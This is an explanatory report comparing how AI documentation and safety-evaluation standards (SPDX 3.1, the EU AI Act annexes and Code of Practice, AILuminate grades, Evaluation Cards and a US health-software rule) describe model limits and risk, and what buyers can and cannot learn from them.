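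SPDX (2026) released a candidate version 3.1 for testing in January, and some features may still change. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists readiness for the AI Act among the aims of the updated profiles. The candidate also adds a separate Safety profile for the documents that industries such as carmaking and aviation need to show that a system meets their safety standards. Buyers will have to remember that this profile covers evidence of engineering work, not whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests.

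### What EU law makes developers disclose

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to the companies that build products on them, which the Act calls downstream providers. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and help them meet their own legal duties. Our retailer would be a downstream provider if it built its agent for the EU market.

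The minimum information that developers must give customers is listed in Annex XII of the EU AI Act. It includes the model's intended tasks, usage policy, release date, size, licence, input and output formats, integration instructions, and information about the training data. Safety test results are not on the list. A developer might still have to disclose some results to give customers a good understanding of the model's limits, but the Act doesn't specify which ones or how to measure them. Many open-source models are exempt from these requirements.

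Under Annex XI, regulators can also get information about the training process and the reasons for the main design choices, which Annex XII doesn't cover. Annex XI includes nearly everything in Annex XII, but it doesn't mention how a model works with outside software and hardware. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) is therefore nearly right when it calls Annex XII a strict subset of Annex XI.

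The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, turns both lists into a Model Documentation Form. Each item is marked for downstream providers, for the AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) or for national authorities. The regulators receive their items only on request, and each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The form is not public, but developers must separately publish a summary of their training data.

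A buyer can't count on receiving a completed form. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 53 but can do so another way.

The main change in 2026 came in August, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching the duties, which have applied to new models since August 2025. Fines give developers a reason to supply the listed information, but they don't settle what "limitation" or "acceptable risk" means.

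A draft European standard on AI risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, according to iTeh's *AI Risk Management*. Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure and tolerate very different failure rates. Trinity College Dublin's *Regulatory Compliance of LLM Risk Assessments* points out that the EU AI Act also doesn't explain how a product's maker should use a risk assessment of the underlying model.

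### Where information runs out in recruitment

Punzi and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to examine these rules in practice. Their example is a system that reads CVs and job descriptions, scores how well they match, and gives recruiters a shortlist. It uses another company's language model without further training. Under the Act, the bank's software team would be the system's provider, and its human resources department would be the deployer.

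The study breaks the Act's main technical requirements for high-risk systems into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is which facts about a candidate the bank assumes will predict job performance. The team can partly answer this by deleting a fact from test CVs, such as a candidate's university, and checking whether the scores change. If the model is open, the team could also analyse how it weighs different features.

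Another question is whether the team can see the whole calculation behind a score, including the parts that other companies' software performs. If the model is closed, the team can't, and has to rely on documents such as the developer's model card. A further question is what could go wrong because of a supplier. The bank can watch for sudden changes in its rankings, but it may not know that the developer is about to update the model.

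The consequences affect the applicant, who can ask for an explanation of a decision. The human resources department has to give one, but it depends on the software team, which depends on the developer.

The Act's remedy is a written agreement in which the supplier promises the necessary information, technical access and help. The AI Office may recommend voluntary model terms for such agreements, but Punzi and colleagues found that it had not yet published any. Without them, each customer has to negotiate with a developer that usually has more expertise and bargaining power.

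This legal analysis uses a simplified example. It doesn't measure how often developers refuse to answer, and nobody has yet tested the questions in a user study. Most of the gaps it identifies are missing signals. But the bank would misread a complete Annex XII file if it took the file as evidence that the model was suitable for ranking job applicants, because a developer can supply everything Annex XII lists without testing that use.

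### How AILuminate grades a system

AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. It defines what it measures, unlike the EU's form. Version 1.0, released in December 2024, sends a system thousands of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, hate, and suicide and self-harm. A group of AI models then checks each response against the benchmark's written standard. MLCommons keeps half of its 24,000 prompts secret so that developers can't train their systems on them.

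The grade depends on the share of responses that violate the standard. For four of the five grades, MLCommons compares that share with that of a reference system, which it built from openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. For illustration, the last column below uses an assumed violation rate of 2% for the reference system.

| Grade | Rule | Failure rate if the reference fails on 2% |
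|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% of responses violate the standard | Below 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
| Fair | Between 1.5 and 3 times the reference rate | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | Above 6% |

"Good" therefore means "about as safe as the reference system", but a buyer could easily take it to mean "safe enough to deploy". In this example, systems that failed on 1.1% and 2.9% of prompts would both be "good", although the second failed more than twice as often.

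A grade can also change even if the system stays the same. If a later edition used a reference system that failed on only 1% of prompts, the system with a 2.9% failure rate would drop to "fair", while the one with a 1.1% rate would remain "good". A retailer comparing grades from two editions would need to know whether the reference had changed.

Combining hazards into one grade hides differences between them. Our retailer's agent is more likely to meet a customer in distress than someone asking about chemical weapons, so the result for self-harm would be more useful than the overall grade. The first version also tested single prompts, not long conversations, and didn't test whether an agent would pay out a refund it shouldn't.

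The relative scale is useful because nobody knows what failure rate is acceptable for every use, and a comparison with ordinary open models at least gives buyers a fixed reference point within one edition. Buyers can avoid most of the mistakes above by asking for the failure rates behind the grade.

### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system that gathers published test results, descriptions of the tests, and information about the models into a single record, without assigning grades. The researchers based the record's contents on a review of 52 papers and interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff to refine it.

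The system traces each score through up to five levels: a family of tests, a collection that combines several tests, the individual test, a subset of it, and the scoring rule. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" can find out that the number is the accuracy Artificial Analysis reported for one part of the MATH-500 test.

Each card then flags the settings needed to repeat the test, measures how much of the test's documentation is available, shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and warns if results from different sources or setups diverge. Researchers can see the technical fields, while the default view uses plain language. If the settings are missing, the plain-language view shows that nobody documented how the model was prompted. This helps with the problem of defaults, because a reader can't mistake a blank for a good result.

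Reuel and colleagues applied the cards to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. They grouped the results by model, test and scoring rule, and 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one basic setting. The most common omissions were the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. For the 180 combinations of model and test where both the developer and an outsider had reported results, outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and developers supplied none.

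These figures describe what the system collected, which may be less than what developers published. A developer might give the temperature in a system card that never entered the database. The same caution applies to the finding that the median test had only 10.7% of the expected documentation, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. Only 211 of the 635 tests had a matching description from the tool that supplies much of this information, so the tool had probably produced nothing for the median test. That test may be well documented elsewhere.

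Independent checks are rare. In the study, 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported comparable results, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups (52%). These groups are less than 1% of the total and may not be typical, and the threshold doesn't account for chance variation between runs, so the result doesn't mean that half of all published scores are unreliable.

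Before comparing anything, the system has to recognize when two names refer to the same thing. One source may list a model as "gpt-4", another as "gpt-4-0613" and a third as "OpenAI GPT-4". Reuel and colleagues match such variants, for both models and tests, to stable identifiers and keep a list of the aliases. Without this step, results for one model would be scattered across several records and nobody would notice that they conflicted.

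Treating two names as the same model can also create errors. "gpt-4-0613" is a fixed version from June 2023, while OpenAI has pointed the plain name "gpt-4" at different versions over time. Merging results for the two names could make a change in the model look like a disagreement between testers. A list of aliases is even less help when one name has two meanings, as "Fable 5.1" does in Anthropic's system card, because only the surrounding text can show which meaning applies.

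### Model information in health software

US health regulators have gone further than most by making a form of model card compulsory. A rule that the Department of Health and Human Services finalized in December 2023 requires developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply. The rule lists 31 items, including a tool's purpose, the uses its developer warns against, how the developer checked for fairness, and how well the tool performed in tests.

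The rule also requires the software to tell the user when some items, such as results of testing on outside data, are unavailable. A hospital can then distinguish "no outside test results available" from a page that someone forgot to fill in. But the rule doesn't set a minimum accuracy or a single measure of fairness, and it doesn't require a doctor to read the information before acting on a prediction.

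In December 2025, the department proposed withdrawing these model-card requirements as part of a wider plan to reduce the rules for certified health software. The proposal is evidence that a government can come to see compulsory documentation as a burden, but weaker evidence about whether the documentation worked. To judge that, one would want to know how often hospital staff opened the information, whether they understood it, and whether any hospital rejected or changed a tool because of it.

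### Format, vocabulary and action compared

| Standard | Format | Vocabulary | What the receiver must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPDX 3.0.1, safety-risk field | Fixed | Four borrowed levels, but the producer chooses the scenario | Nothing specified |
| CycloneDX 1.7, model card | Fixed | Common topics, with answers in free text | Nothing specified |
| EU Annex XII and the Code's form | Minimum contents, and a common form for signatories | Little on safety results or acceptable risk | Meet its own legal duties, with little guidance on using the developer's information |
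| AILuminate 1.0 | Five grades | Defined hazards and cut-offs, mostly relative to a reference system | Nothing specified |
| Evaluation Cards | One record for each test | Matched names and listed settings, but not how good a score must be | Nothing, by design |
| US health-software rule | A list of required items | Common topics, with few common measures | Nothing specified for the doctor |

The last column is empty partly by design, since a standards body can't know whether a flagged text belongs to a children's game or a police archive. But a company that adopts one of these standards still has to decide what its staff or software will do with each value.

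### Should definitions be stricter?

The case for stricter definitions is strongest where software acts on a value without anyone reading it, as when a program accepts every model marked "low risk". Common definitions would also let buyers compare suppliers without repeating every test.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose a minimum set of fields for model cards and an identifier for each known AI safety hazard, modelled on the CVE numbers for security flaws. Two companies could use the identifier to confirm that they were discussing the same hazard and to check whether a developer had fixed it. This would be useful, but someone would have to decide when two problems count as the same hazard. If a model gives dangerous advice in response to a hundred differently worded prompts, those failures could be recorded under one identifier or under a hundred.

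One objection is that it is too early to agree on definitions. SPDX's risk field shows the danger because it combines a product-safety method from 2015 with a note about a law that was still under negotiation. Once companies have built software around a data field, correcting its meaning can break that software or, worse, leave the old and new meanings in use together. Waiting also has a downside, since companies already act on "high" and "safe" without agreed definitions. Recording which edition of a definition each value uses would make later corrections less risky.

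Critics also worry about box-ticking. A developer under pressure can fill every field with statements that are true but useless, and CVSS shows that people may use a well-defined scale without reading the definitions. Reuel and colleagues argue that new checklists repeat work developers have already done for model cards, and that few people have adopted such documentation. They therefore collect most of their information automatically, which saves effort. However, a language model writes some of the test descriptions, so a wrong entry may be the tool's mistake rather than the producer's.

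The third objection is the amount of work involved, which is hardest on small producers. A bank may have the staff to answer 488 questions, but two people who publish a model in their spare time don't. In the survey of model publishers and users, both groups expected developers to resist machine-readable bills of materials. The EU acknowledges this problem by exempting many open-source models, but the exemption doesn't remove the work. If a developer leaves out its test conditions, every company that uses the model may have to discover them separately, which could take more work in total.

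These objections are much stronger against a universal definition of harm than against a requirement to identify what was tested. A developer can record the exact model version, system prompt, filters, languages and grader without agreeing with anyone about what counts as hateful. It already knows most of these facts when it runs the test. The remaining difficulty is coordination, and Reuel and colleagues write that coordination problems "are not solved by adding another standard in isolation". Filling in the fields that existing formats already have would help more than creating a seventh format for the same facts.
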